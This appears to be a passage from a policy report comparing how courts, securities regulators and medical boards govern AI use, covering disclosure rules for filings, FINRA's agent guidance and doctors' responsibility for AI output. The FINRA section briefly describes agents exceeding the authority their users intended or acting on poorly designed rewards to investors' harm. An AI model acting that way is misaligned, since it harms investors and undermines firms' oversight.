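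Some rules protect confidential information rather than guard against invented cases. At the Court of International Trade, at least three judges require filers to identify AI-drafted text and to certify that using the program disclosed no confidential business information to anyone unauthorised. After the notice is filed, any party may ask the court for relief. A manufacturer whose opponent has its trade secrets on file would want to know if that opponent had used a chatbot. The ordinary signature under Rule 11 doesn't disclose this, since that rule concerns whether a paper has a basis in law and fact.

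### Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition

In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, a plaintiff in Colorado challenged the constitutionality of compelling such statements. Hessert asked Nina Wang, a federal district judge, to vacate a reference to the standing order on AI, arguing that the order was inapplicable and unconstitutional. According to Hessert, the order compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied due process and equal protection, encroached on work product (material that a party prepares for litigation and can usually withhold) and amounted to legislating from the bench. On 17 April 2026 Wang rejected all of this in two sentences: "These arguments are without merit. This request is DENIED."

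*No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints the ruling and what appears to be the standing order at issue. The order is unusually broad, requiring every filing to include a certification of whether generative AI was used, signed by everyone who contributed to the drafting. If AI drafted any part of the filing, each signer must also certify that a human reviewed the language for accuracy and that the legal citations are real.

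Wang gave no reasons, so the post offers its own. Courts already require many statements in briefs, such as word counts and certificates that the other side has received a copy, and forbid others, such as personal insults to the judge. The First Amendment generally allows these rules, and the post argues that the same is true of rules requiring AI disclosure. This is persuasive for a plain statement of whether a filer used AI, because it expresses no opinion and reveals little.

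The ruling is weak precedent because one trial judge issued it in response to one litigant, and it does not bind other judges. The work-product objection would be stronger against a rule that required people to hand over their prompts. According to Lebovits, a New York court held in *Assini v. Hayward* that an unrepresented party's prompts, written solely in anticipation of litigation, were conditionally protected as litigation material.

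### New York's Part 161

In New York, by contrast, courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from preparing papers with AI, provided they meet the duties that apply to anyone who files. Nor should courts require them to disclose AI use when they submit a paper. The New York State Unified Court System set out this policy in the order adopting Part 161 of its court rules, which has applied to civil and criminal cases in every state court since 1 June 2026.

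A judge who wants a rule anyway may write one, and the order encourages judges to use the model rule attached to it. The model rule includes a warning that AI tools can invent information and citations. Anyone who uses such a tool must carefully review the paper and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material. By signing the paper, the person certifies having done so, and no separate form is needed. Filers don't have to say whether they used AI.

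The policy does not cover evidence. A tenant's brief is a "paper", but her photograph of mould is not, and a judge may still demand to know whether AI altered it. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which drafted Part 161, explained that the authenticity of evidence may depend on whether AI helped to create it. The quality of a legal argument does not depend on whether a person or AI wrote it.

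The committee concluded that "no useful purpose is served" by asking filers to disclose AI use. It reasoned that a court can sanction a filer for an unchecked paper that contains something false, whether or not AI was involved. If the filer has checked the paper, what drafted it makes no difference to the judge, and any suspicion that disclosure aroused would be unwarranted. The policy applies only at filing, so a judge who later finds a suspicious citation can still ask where it came from.

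The committee's other main reason was consistency. Grossman, Grimm and Brown had complained in 2023 that lawyers had to check in each case whether an AI order applied. They proposed that courts instead issue public notices or adopt consistent court-wide rules after publication and comment. The committee cited a published version of their article, and Maura Grossman was by then a member, so New York's decision doesn't independently confirm their argument.

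The rules are inconsistent, though, even within a single court. The committee's own appendix lists three standing orders from the section of the Cook County court in Chicago that handles mortgage foreclosures. Two require a homeowner to disclose AI use even if it was only to analyse the bank's papers, while the third expressly requires no disclosure. In Texas, the federal district court based in Dallas requires a notice on the first page, while the one based in Houston issued a general warning in May 2025 that signers are responsible for whatever AI drafts. But a judge in the Houston court's Brownsville division has required a certificate from everyone.

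Part 161 was meant partly to prevent a patchwork of rules in New York, but it only says what courts "should" do and hasn't prevented one either. The policy was still new in August 2026, when Lebovits named five trial judges in New York City who required lawyers to say whether they had used generative AI, and a sixth who required them to affirm the accuracy of any AI-generated content. Justice Aaron Maslow in Brooklyn has the most demanding rule. Every motion must state whether generative AI was used, and if so the lawyer must identify the tool, the documents and the affected portions, and certify a review. A certification that satisfies the judge in Staten Island might not satisfy Maslow.

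Illinois reached the same position on disclosure before New York did. Its Supreme Court allows litigants, lawyers and judges to use AI if they comply with legal and ethical standards, and its policy is that pleadings should not have to disclose that use. Parties in hearings before the Illinois Human Rights Commission also need not disclose AI use, but they cannot offer it as a defence for false content.

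### How the two sides answer each other

In January 2024, a federal judge in the Northern District of Illinois responded to critics by revising a standing order that required disclosure of AI use. The judge explained that disclosure helped the court confirm the parties' legal research and was not meant to discourage AI use or bring closer scrutiny on anyone who disclosed it. The judge also saw no need to define "generative AI", since nobody had yet felt compelled to disclose using a spell checker or Westlaw.

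These assurances are hard to reconcile. It is hard to see how disclosure helps to confirm anything unless the judge reads disclosed briefs more closely than others, but closer reading gives careful lawyers a reason not to disclose. The point about definitions is also less convincing now. As Lebovits notes, the main legal research platforms have AI built in, and public search engines show AI-written summaries whether or not the user wants them. A court that requires disclosure also has to decide how to treat people who honestly didn't realise they had used AI.

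A technology-neutral duty mostly avoids this problem. The committee's draft of Part 161 covered generative AI, while the final version covers AI in general, a far larger category. That change would have extended a disclosure rule to all sorts of software, but it hardly matters under Part 161 because filers must get their citations right whether or not they use AI.

A better reply to the committee is that untrained people learn nothing from having to sign their papers. The committee didn't expect unrepresented parties to have trouble understanding that they must review their papers. But it also said the model rule served a "vital, additional purpose" by making people aware that these programs invent things. If that awareness is vital, it is odd to let each judge decide whether to adopt the rule. Where a judge hasn't adopted it, a tenant may sign her brief without anyone having told her that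 chatbots make up cases.

That is an argument for warning people, which a court can do without asking them to disclose anything. The committee was considering adding guidance on AI to the information that unrepresented litigants receive at the start of a case, along with videos for the courts' self-help website. The tenant would see this guidance before she wrote anything, rather than seeing a disclosure form at the end, if at all.

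Disclosure rules can also do harm if they deter people from using a tool that helps them. Lebovits cites a Canadian study from August 2026 in which judges found self-represented litigants' filings clearer and better organised than before, though their arguments were not much better. A litigant who thinks that disclosing AI use will count against her may forgo that help, or may use AI without saying so.

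Hawaii's federal court adopted a compromise in November 2023. Its general order requires a declaration from anyone who relies on an "unverified source", which covers both AI-generated briefs and generic briefs that a person wrote for money without tailoring them to the case. Filers don't need a declaration if all their sources can be found on a standard research tool such as Westlaw. This exception largely meets the committee's objection, since people who cite only cases that can be found have nothing to declare. But a filer without access to Westlaw may not know whether the exception applies, and at least one judge in the same court separately requires filers to name any AI tool they use.

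Confidentiality is the hardest issue for those who rely on the signature. The committee's reasoning works for accuracy because the judge can check the finished paper, but the judge can't tell from the paper whether someone else's secrets were leaked. Courts that handle trade secrets or medical records therefore have a stronger reason to ask about AI than a court hearing a parking ticket dispute. They may do better to ask before anyone uploads the material, since a disclosure filed with the brief comes too late to prevent a leak.

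### How many courts take each side

In June 2026, Ropes & Gray's tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, labelled 145 entries as requiring disclosure, verification or both, 357 as suggesting caution and five as prohibiting AI. On their face, these counts suggest that courts strongly prefer the lighter approach of urging caution.

The figures don't show that, because the tracker counts court decisions as well as rules. A decision reprimanding one lawyer for one bad brief can become an entry. The tracker also groups disclosure with verification, which the two sides want to separate. A rule that filers must verify AI output but need not mention it could be in the same group as General Order 210. The tracker had 688 entries about AI in filings in that June count and 943 in another, probably later, count, so any total goes out of date quickly.

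Appendix 8 is older and smaller, but it suits the question better because almost all its entries are rules, orders or policies, and it records disclosure and certification separately. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence took the entries from a list that the group Responsible AI in Legal Services last updated in June 2025. Most are American, with a few from Canada and New Zealand.

| What the entry requires | Entries out of 90 |
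|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | 61 |
| A separate certification that someone checked the output | 43 |
| Neither; information about risks or existing duties only | 19 |
| No AI in preparing filings | 6 |

The categories overlap, and 42 entries require both disclosure and certification. Among courts that had written AI rules by mid-2025, disclosure was the usual choice. But a judge who thinks the signature is enough often has no reason to write a rule. Lebovits, for example, agrees with Part 161 and has added no AI rule of his own. Lists of AI rules leave such judges out, so they make disclosure look more common among courts as a whole than it is.

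The classification is also rough. The committee used Harvey, an AI tool for lawyers, to extract and sort the provisions, and warned that nobody had comprehensively reviewed the results. Some rules appear more than once. An Ohio court copied Starr's choice between promising not to use AI and promising to check its output, but the study records Starr's order as requiring disclosure and the Ohio order as not requiring it.

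A committee opposed to disclosure disclosed its own use of AI, and the disclosure was useful because the committee admitted that its checking was incomplete. This is a little awkward, but a lawyer who files a brief can't sensibly make the same admission, because signing it already means promising that the checking is done.

### The Federal Court of Canada

The Federal Court of Canada has separate documents on AI use for the parties and for itself. In its notice to the parties, which the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence included in its study, the court asks them to inform it and each other if they have used AI to generate content in a document. The declaration goes in the document's first paragraph, and the court's sample is one sentence stating that AI was used to generate content. The filer doesn't have to name the tool, mark the passages or sign a separate certificate.

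In its December 2023 principles for its own work, the court undertook not to use AI in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. Parties, by contrast, may use AI freely but must say so each time.

New York's staff policy has no rule requiring disclosure of AI use, and Part 161 discourages such a rule for filers. The Canadian approach is more open for both courts and filers, and a litigant can at least see that the court has accepted limits of its own. Sending the declaration to the other side is also sensible, because the opposing lawyer often has the most reason to look up a doubtful case. But the rules vary between Canadian courts. Yukon's Supreme Court asks parties which tool they used and for what purpose, while Manitoba's Court of King's Bench asks how they used AI.

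### One invented case under each kind of rule

Suppose a tenant's brief in an eviction case cites four real decisions on a landlord's duty to make repairs and a fifth that a chatbot invented. In one version a lawyer prepared the brief, and in the other the tenant did, but neither looked up the cases.

Under New York's approach, the lawyer and the tenant both vouch for the paper by signing it, and the judge can sanction either. The lawyer also faces professional discipline for a false statement of law to a court. The tenant has no licence to lose, but she can still face a financial sanction. Lebovits reports that in May 2026 a New York appeals court, in *Julien v. Arthur*, sanctioned an unrepresented litigant $250 for citing one nonexistent case.

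She might argue that New York's general rule covers only false statements of fact and frivolous legal arguments, and that her legal argument isn't frivolous because four real cases support it. The model rule closes this gap because anyone who signs a paper certifies that it contains no fictitious cases. New York courts had already punished lawyers for fictional citations under the general rule, so this defense would probably fail anyway, but the model rule gives her fairer notice.

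Under a rule like General Order 210, the lawyer must either check his filing and discover the fake, or certify a check he didn't do, which turns carelessness into a lie. A certification has its best chance of working when the filer faces this choice. The tenant may face it too if she knows about the form, and she can check by "other reliable means" without paying for a legal database. If she doesn't know about the form, she files without it and breaks two rules instead of one.

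The tenant cannot meet some certification rules on her own. A standing order of the 394th District Court in Texas applies to self-represented litigants, but requires a lawyer licensed in Texas to verify anything that generative AI contributed. Lawyers can do this routinely, but the tenant would have to hire one to check her brief, and she probably can't afford to. Although the order applies the same rule to everyone, it comes close to banning her from using AI.

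The broad Colorado rule requires a statement even from people who did not use AI, so a missing statement shows only that the filer overlooked the rule. It also requires everyone who helped with the drafting to sign. If the tenant's nephew wrote two paragraphs for her, he has to sign too.

An outright ban on AI makes both briefs improper, whether or not their citations are accurate. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, the *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* forbids lawyers and self-represented parties to use AI to prepare a filing, but exempts information from legal search engines such as Westlaw and internet search engines such as Google. The lawyer could use research from the AI features of a paid database and argue that the exemption covers it. The exemption doesn't cover the tenant's free chatbot, although she could presumably rely on the AI summary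 at the top of a Google search, which may be no more reliable.

Now suppose all five cases are real. Under New York's approach, nothing happens to either filer. Under a disclosure rule, a tenant who left out the form has still broken the rule, and the judge decides what happens to her. Mealey's *Pro Se Plaintiffs’ Failure To Comply With AI Certifications Nets Different Results* (2025) describes federal rulings from Georgia and North Carolina on two self-represented plaintiffs who had omitted required AI certifications. One court struck the plaintiff's motion for summary judgment and demanded an explanation of citations that might have been fabricated. The other viewed AI disclosure as a protection for the court and declined to use it against filings. If more judges follow the first court, a tenant could have an accurate brief struck because she didn't know the form existed.

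## The case for binding licensed firms: securities regulators

A tenant can break a court's AI rule without knowing it exists. Securities regulators mostly avoid this problem by addressing their rules to firms, which employ people to read them. American brokerage firms answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under SEC supervision. Investment advisers, who charge for advice and owe their clients a fiduciary duty, generally register with the SEC or a state.

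FINRA oversees roughly 3,184 firms with 146,826 branch offices and more than 639,000 registered representatives, according to SEC figures reported in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). These representatives are licensed to deal in securities on a firm's behalf. Each firm has to supervise its own representatives, so FINRA can influence all 639,000 by examining about three thousand firms, without having to watch the millions of investors those firms serve.

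A firm is also well placed to supervise. It picks the software, can read its employees' messages, and keeps the records that an examiner may want two years later. It also handles other people's money. A broker who passes a chatbot's bad tip to 200 customers loses their money and may earn commissions for it, while an investor who acts on the tip herself loses only her own savings.

### One standard for people and software

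FINRA intends its rules to be technology-neutral, so its *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) added no requirements for generative AI and left firms' existing ones in place.

Suppose a representative uses a model to draft an email recommending a bond fund to a retired customer, and the model understates the fund's fees. FINRA's content standards for communications with the public are the same whether a person or a program wrote them, so the firm is responsible for the misleading email. Because the email recommends an investment, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest also applies, which requires brokers to put retail customers' interests ahead of their own when they make recommendations. The firm must also keep a copy of the email and have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business.

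The duty to supervise goes further than the technology-neutral duty that New York applies to court papers. A lawyer's signature covers one paper, and a judge usually learns of a bad paper only after it is filed. A brokerage firm must have a working supervisory system before anything goes wrong, so FINRA can object to poor procedures even if no customer has lost money. FINRA also expects firms to evaluate generative AI tools before deploying them. A firm that uses such a tool to review employees' correspondence should have procedures covering data privacy and the model's accuracy and reliability.

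All this also applies to other companies' tools, including AI features embedded in products the firm already has. An update that adds a drafting button to the firm's email program can therefore create compliance work before anyone has decided to adopt AI. The SEC's amended privacy rule, Regulation S-P, similarly makes firms responsible for safeguarding customer data that service providers can access. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, advises firms to bind vendors to the same standards by contract and to make sure vendors don't train models on client data. A regulator with no direct authority over a provider can still influence it through the firms that buy from it.

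General duties leave few gaps, but they give firms little direction. FINRA warned that generative AI could affect virtually every area of a firm's obligations, but a ten-person firm can't tell from that where to begin. Testing is also difficult. Cahill's *AI Model Validation in Regulated Financial Firms* (2026) considers how older methods of checking models may need to change for systems whose output varies. A firm could test its drafting tool on the bond fund, get the right fees, and still send out the wrong ones the next day.

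### Agents that work for the firm

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report, released on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's section on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, says that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it, mishandle sensitive data, or take so many steps that nobody can explain the result. A poorly designed reward could also lead it to make decisions that harm investors.

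FINRA suggested that firms think about what systems an agent can access, where a person should oversee it, and how to track and restrict its actions. For example, a firm that uses an agent to process requests to move accounts to another broker could let it read the forms and fill in the transfer screen, but give it no access to trading. The firm could log every step along with the model version, and have an employee approve each transfer before any assets move. If the agent misread a form, the employee would have a chance to catch the error.

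None of these controls is compulsory. Even storing logs of prompts and outputs is only something that firms "may want to consider". But the duty to supervise is binding, so a firm that ignores the suggestions needs another way to show that its supervision is reasonable.

On 27 January 2026, FINRA published a note on what firms were doing with agents (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by Greg Ruppert, the executive who helps lead FINRA's work on generative AI, described six types of agent that firms were beginning to explore. Some hold conversations or write software, while others look for fraud or monitor trading for manipulation. Trade execution agents analyse the market, devise strategies and carry out the trades, with varying amounts of human oversight.

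Ruppert observed that agents lack employees' tacit knowledge and may be less predictable than ordinary supervision assumes. A human broker who got an email at midnight with an instruction to sell a customer's entire portfolio would probably phone the customer first. A firm can't assume an agent would do the same unless someone has built in that step. But the note, like the report, created no new requirements.

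FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. Its suggested safeguards include narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, according to Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. Taken literally, the last safeguard would rule out the trade execution agents that Ruppert had described less than a year earlier. These are also suggestions, so a firm may still use such an agent, but it should expect an examiner to ask why.

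Some large firms already treat agents rather like junior staff. According to Saurack, the bank BNY has 134 "digital employees", each with its own login and a human manager responsible for training and quality control. Morgan Stanley planned to test assistants that talk to wealth management clients at all hours, but said it would give them no autonomy over portfolio decisions. This is how the licensing model should work, though the firms may have been cautious for business reasons as much as regulatory ones.

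### The conflicts rule that the SEC withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed new requirements for brokers and advisers that used predictive data analytics, AI or similar tools in their interactions with investors. *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* (Swan and Appelman, 2025) explains that firms would have had to evaluate the conflicts of interest involved. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*, the proposal was meant to stop firms from using the technology to influence investors' behaviour in ways that benefited the firm and harmed the investor.

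A trading app might earn money on every trade and identify which customers trade more after a late-night notification. A notification that says only that the market has moved may not count as a recommendation, so Regulation Best Interest would not apply. The proposal covered interactions with investors generally, so it could have applied to the app's design even if the app never recommended a share.

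Breadth was also the main complaint. Brian Daly, then a lawyer in private practice, criticised the wide definition of covered technologies in an opinion article summarised in Akin's *Brian Daly Authors Op-Ed in Bloomberg Law* (2024). The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. A definition that covers a manipulative app might also cover a harmless retirement calculator, and a firm would have to spend money showing that the calculator was harmless.

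On 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew this proposal and 13 others. Its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), gives no reasons. The best clue is the SEC chairman Paul Atkins's testimony to Congress nine days earlier. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers, Investment Companies and Broker-Dealers* quotes him as promising to consider how rules overlap and how regulatory burdens build. That might explain why the SEC withdrew a group of its previous leadership's proposals, but it doesn't show what the agency thought of this one.

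The SEC could have narrowed the definition, as the federal evidence committee did with its draft rule after a similar complaint. If the SEC returns to the subject, it must publish a new proposal and take comments again. Until then, only general duties, such as FINRA's rules on fair dealing, apply to the late-night notifications.

### Whether a prompt is a record

Brokers must preserve communications relating to their business, as Skadden's *How and When SEC Recordkeeping Rules May Apply to AI-Generated Content* (2024) notes. This duty plainly covers an email to a customer, whether a person or an AI drafted it. It is much less clear whether the firm must also keep the prompt a representative typed to get the draft. In July 2026 Saurack wrote that neither the SEC nor FINRA had decided this question.

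The disagreement is over whether prompting a model is more like searching the internet or writing to a colleague. Firms have not historically kept searches as records, but they do have to keep internal messages. Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* gives arguments for treating at least some prompts like searches. A communication ordinarily passes from one person to another, whereas a prompt is closer to a command, like telling a spreadsheet to calculate something. Firms also have to keep only communications that relate to their "business as such", and many prompts have little to do with that. For example, an employee who asks for help drafting the firm's written procedures may not be doing that kind of business.

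The contrary argument is that a prompt can reveal intent that the output does not. Suppose a representative asks a model for an email that persuades a widow to move her pension into an annuity and plays down the cost of leaving early. The email may look merely incomplete, and an examiner who saw only the email would not know that the omission was deliberate.

Firms have a stronger reason to keep prompts when they use AI agents. If an agent mishandles a transfer, its instructions and intermediate outputs may be the only evidence of how that happened. A firm that has deleted them can't produce the audit trail that FINRA recommends, even if the law didn't require the firm to keep them.

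Firms have reason to worry about guessing wrong. From 2022 to 2025 the SEC penalised firms for failing to preserve "off-channel" communications, such as WhatsApp messages. In *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, Choe and Patrone (2026) report that the last group of cases, in January 2025, brought penalties of $600,000 to $12 million. They also report the complaint that the policy effectively turned every hallway conversation into a record. The SEC brought no similar actions between then and March 2026, so the immediate danger has eased, but a later commission could take a different view of logs that a firm deleted today.

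Many firms are choosing to be cautious. Saurack suggests treating AI interactions tied to customer information as records by default and keeping them for the usual period, generally at least three years. This seems sensible for customer business, though excessive for minor requests such as tidying up a paragraph. It works only if employees use a platform that the firm can log.

Advisers are subject to a separate recordkeeping rule. On 1 May 2026 two trade groups, the Investment Company Institute and the Investment Adviser Association, asked the SEC to modernise it, citing the off-channel cases as evidence that it is poorly suited to today's technology, according to Edwards (2026), in *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks For Investment Advisers*. They may have to wait, because Daly, who now directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, said in February that questions from 2005 about whether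 emails count as regulatory "correspondence" still resonate.

### When a model would need registration

A registered adviser who uses a model to compare funds is already regulated, and the adviser's duties cover the comparison. Cases where an investor deals with the model directly are harder.

Daly described one such case in the same speech, on 3 February 2026. A fund could offer investors an AI agent, trained on its offering documents, that answered questions in plain English about matters such as fees, redemptions and conflicts of interest. Tunstall (2026), in *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation And Industry Dialogue*, reports that Daly thought regulators might then face questions about whether the model would count as marketing, whether it would require registration as an investment adviser, and how anyone would supervise it. Daly called such questions "solvable" but did not answer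 them.

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser, with some exceptions, as a person or company in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The company offering the model, not the model itself, would therefore presumably have to register.

Much then depends on what the agent tells investors. If an investor asks what the fund charges for early withdrawal and the agent quotes the prospectus, that hardly seems like investment advice. If she gives her age and savings, asks whether to buy, and the agent tells her to put in half, that clearly seems to be advice. A fund could instruct its agent to refuse such questions, but investors will ask them, and the fund would have to test whether the agent refuses.

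The Act also excludes genuine newspapers and magazines of general circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to newsletters that gave impersonal advice to all their readers. Unlike a newsletter, a chatbot can change its recommendation when a user mentions that she has just lost her job, which weakens any comparison a provider might draw between the two. It is also unclear whether free chatbots meet the Act's compensation requirement, and even paying users are buying help with recipes and homework as well as with shares.

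On 23 June, seven House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) asked the SEC when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and requested answers by 31 July. Their letter was about agents connected to brokerage accounts, which Robinhood began to allow in May (InvestmentNews, *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, 2026), but the same question arises for AI that only gives advice. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reported finding no public reply as of 13 August.

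In January, Daly said that models able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). His advice was for advisers who already have a licence, and it leaves open who else needs one.

### How well firms supervise

Licensing is only as good as the supervision it produces, and the evidence on that supervision is mixed. One encouraging sign is that the SEC has used existing law to charge investment advisers with "AI washing", or making false or exaggerated claims about their AI, as Better Markets' *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026) points out.

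But few firms had adopted clear policies on human oversight by August 2026, according to *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026). A quarter of FINRA's members have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. That figure leaves out use that firms don't know about or don't report, such as a representative using a free chatbot on a personal phone. Debevoise recommends training and approved tools to reduce this kind of use, a remedy similar to New York's rollout of Copilot Chat.

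Deterrence may be weakening too. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion in monetary relief, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The figures cover all of securities law, and the agency's leaders say they don't measure success by counting cases. But a firm deciding whether to spend money on logging what its AI agents do will notice that cases are becoming rarer.

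Firms also can't expect detailed instructions soon. In October 2026 Daly told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). AiSeek's *SEC sets November 9 roundtable on machine-readable data and Super Intelligence* (2026) reported that the SEC had scheduled a public roundtable on AI and machine-readable data for 9 November to inform possible future action. The SEC's examination priorities for the coming year include firms' defences against AI-powered cyberattacks, along with familiar subjects such as conflicts of interest and whether compliance programmes work. Saurack expects FINRA to move eventually from guidance to rules on customer communications and supervisory systems, but FINRA had not begun to write any by July.

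### Investors who ask a general-purpose chatbot

Even perfect supervision by firms would miss some investors. Suppose a woman describes her savings to a general-purpose chatbot, which tells her to put most of them into a fund that tracks a single company's shares. She places the order herself in her broker's app. The broker has a record of the order but not of the advice, and because it recommended nothing, Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply. If one of the broker's representatives had given her the same advice, the broker would have had to show that the recommendation served her interests, and FINRA could have asked to see the file.

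Neither the SEC nor FINRA appears to have explained publicly why it accepts this limit. The closest thing to an explanation comes from an SEC commissioner, Peirce (2025), who asked at an earlier roundtable on AI how the agency could keep its guidance from quickly becoming outdated, avoid stifling innovation, and avoid letting the worst cases of misuse define its rules. Daly prefers targeted action and continued discussion with the industry to rulemaking, according to Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda*. He has also said that firms most often cite fear of enforcement or litigation as their reason for holding back on AI. A regulator that thinks its own licensees are too nervous to adopt AI is unlikely to want to extend its rules to new companies.

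There are other reasons not to regulate the investor. People have always taken tips from relatives and newspapers without anyone checking for a licence. A rule against asking a chatbot about shares would be intrusive and almost impossible to enforce, and it would restrict the people securities law is supposed to protect. Fraud statutes still apply to a provider that deceives people, but poor advice from a model isn't fraud if it was given without deception.

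Critics mostly agree that regulators should leave investors free, but want regulators to look at providers instead. A popular model can give similar advice to millions of people, while a relative's bad tip misleads one family. Foster and Sherman warn that agents trained on similar data could make correlated trades and amplify market stress. They object that AI companies have operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework", and urge the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal. That proposal applied to brokers and advisers, so it would not have closed this gap.

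Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, argues that a duty owed by a human adviser should still apply when an autonomous system does the same job. It proposes an "agentic fiduciary" standard, which would hold AI systems to the same standards as human decision-makers. It notes that banking regulators can examine a bank's technology vendors as if they were the bank, while the SEC has a gap in its authority over vendors. But it specifically asks Congress to give new powers to the regulators of credit unions and housing finance, not to the SEC. A power to examine firms' vendors would also not cover a chatbot that no firm supplied to the investor.

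The fiduciary standard would go further, but it needs a limit. If it covered every answer about money, a provider would be acting as a fiduciary when it told a student how bonds work. The 1940 Act focuses on the business of giving advice for compensation, which suggests limiting the standard to services that take in someone's finances and recommend particular trades. The SEC could explain how it reads the Act in such cases without waiting for Congress or deciding the status of every chatbot at once.

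Leaving the matter unsettled also disadvantages licensed firms. A fund that wants to offer the agent Daly described has to consider liability, supervision and possibly registration before it answers any questions. A general-purpose chatbot already answers questions about the same fund. If the fund's lawyers advise against the project, investors will keep asking the chatbot, which may be answering without the current prospectus.

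## The case for binding licensed doctors: medical boards

A brokerage firm picks its own software, so a regulator can fairly hold the firm responsible for what the software does. State medical boards license individual doctors and hold them responsible for mistakes they make while using AI, even though a doctor who works for a hospital often has little say in which tools it buys. Suppose a hospital installs an AI tool that reads chest scans, and both the tool and the radiologist miss a tumour. The board can discipline the radiologist, but it generally has no power over the managers who chose the tool or the company that built it.

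The main argument for binding doctors is that patients rely on them. A patient can't look at the scan again, order another test or ask a colleague, as a radiologist can. If doctors could excuse a mistake by blaming the software, they would have less reason to check its output. Medical boards also need no new statute, because they already judge doctors by the standard of care, which is the skill and caution a reasonable doctor would show in the same situation.

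### The federation's guidance

The fullest account of this position is *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), by the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). FSMB starts from the premise that boards regulate doctors, not tools, and warns boards against overreaching. It says that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding properly to its advice. It also says that boards should apply more scrutiny as a tool comes closer to practising medicine, so software that recommends a treatment deserves more attention than software that books appointments.

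The report asks doctors to have reasons both for following AI advice and for rejecting it. If a tool recommends a new drug and the doctor prescribes it, she should be prepared to explain why. Prescribing it only because the tool recommended it may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient recovers. If she rejects the recommendation, she should write down her reasons and be ready to defend them if the patient does badly. She also can't leave the tool's output out of the record.

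These duties are sensible but slightly uneven. A doctor who disagrees with the tool has to document her reasoning, while one who agrees only has to record how she used the output and have an explanation available if asked. Agreeing is less work, which gives doctors a poor incentive at the end of a long shift, and the report itself warns about doctors relying too much on AI and losing their skills.

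The guidance on informed consent amounts to a disclosure rule. Doctors should tell patients when and how they use AI, and should get consent before using it in their care, partly because the tool may take in patients' data. Doctors must also be able to explain the diagnosis and the options themselves. New York's committee rejected requiring disclosure for court papers because a judge can check them. The case for disclosure is stronger in medicine because a patient usually can't check a diagnosis.

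The report recommends regular accredited courses on what AI can and can't do. It treats ignoring useful AI as a failing too, since patients may miss out on better care. Doctors must also review notes that AI writes for them. Inadequate records were a basis for 6% of boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, before AI note-taking became common.

FSMB adopted three more policies in May 2026, but none seems to have replaced this one, which FSMB still lists as its AI policy. The closest in subject is a report on the oversight of clinical decision-making. *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy, describes the report as a study of how outside parties influence doctors' judgment, for example through restrictive employment terms. The report could help a doctor whose employer insists on a particular tool, but it isn't new guidance on AI.

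### Tools the doctor did not choose

Brad Sherman, a lawyer who speaks for the federation but was giving personal views, explains in *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* that it only advises its 69 member boards. The boards license and discipline doctors, and each decides whether to follow the guidance. Sherman cites a review of public minutes from 63 boards, which found that 24 had put AI on the agenda since 2023. Most were still learning about the subject.

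In an early statement, *Artificial/Augmented Intelligence* (2024), the Oregon Medical Board says it will continue to hold doctors responsible for the care they provide. It expects them to understand AI well enough to judge its output and guard against bias, "regardless of who introduces AI into the practice". A doctor whose hospital installs a tool therefore has to learn how it works, just as a doctor who bought one does.

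Washington's medical commission was due to consider a stricter policy after August 2026, according to the American Medical Association (AMA). The AMA says the draft makes the doctor fully responsible for any harm from an AI tool, even if the tool itself failed or an employer or insurer required the doctor to use it.

The AMA, which represents doctors, objects that no other medical product works this way. Its chief executive, John Whyte, argues that doctors will use AI as little as possible if they must answer for flaws they had no reason to suspect. The AMA wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to know a tool's risks and prevent harm. It asks for exceptions where an employer required the tool, or where the tool malfunctioned and the doctor had reasonably reviewed its output.

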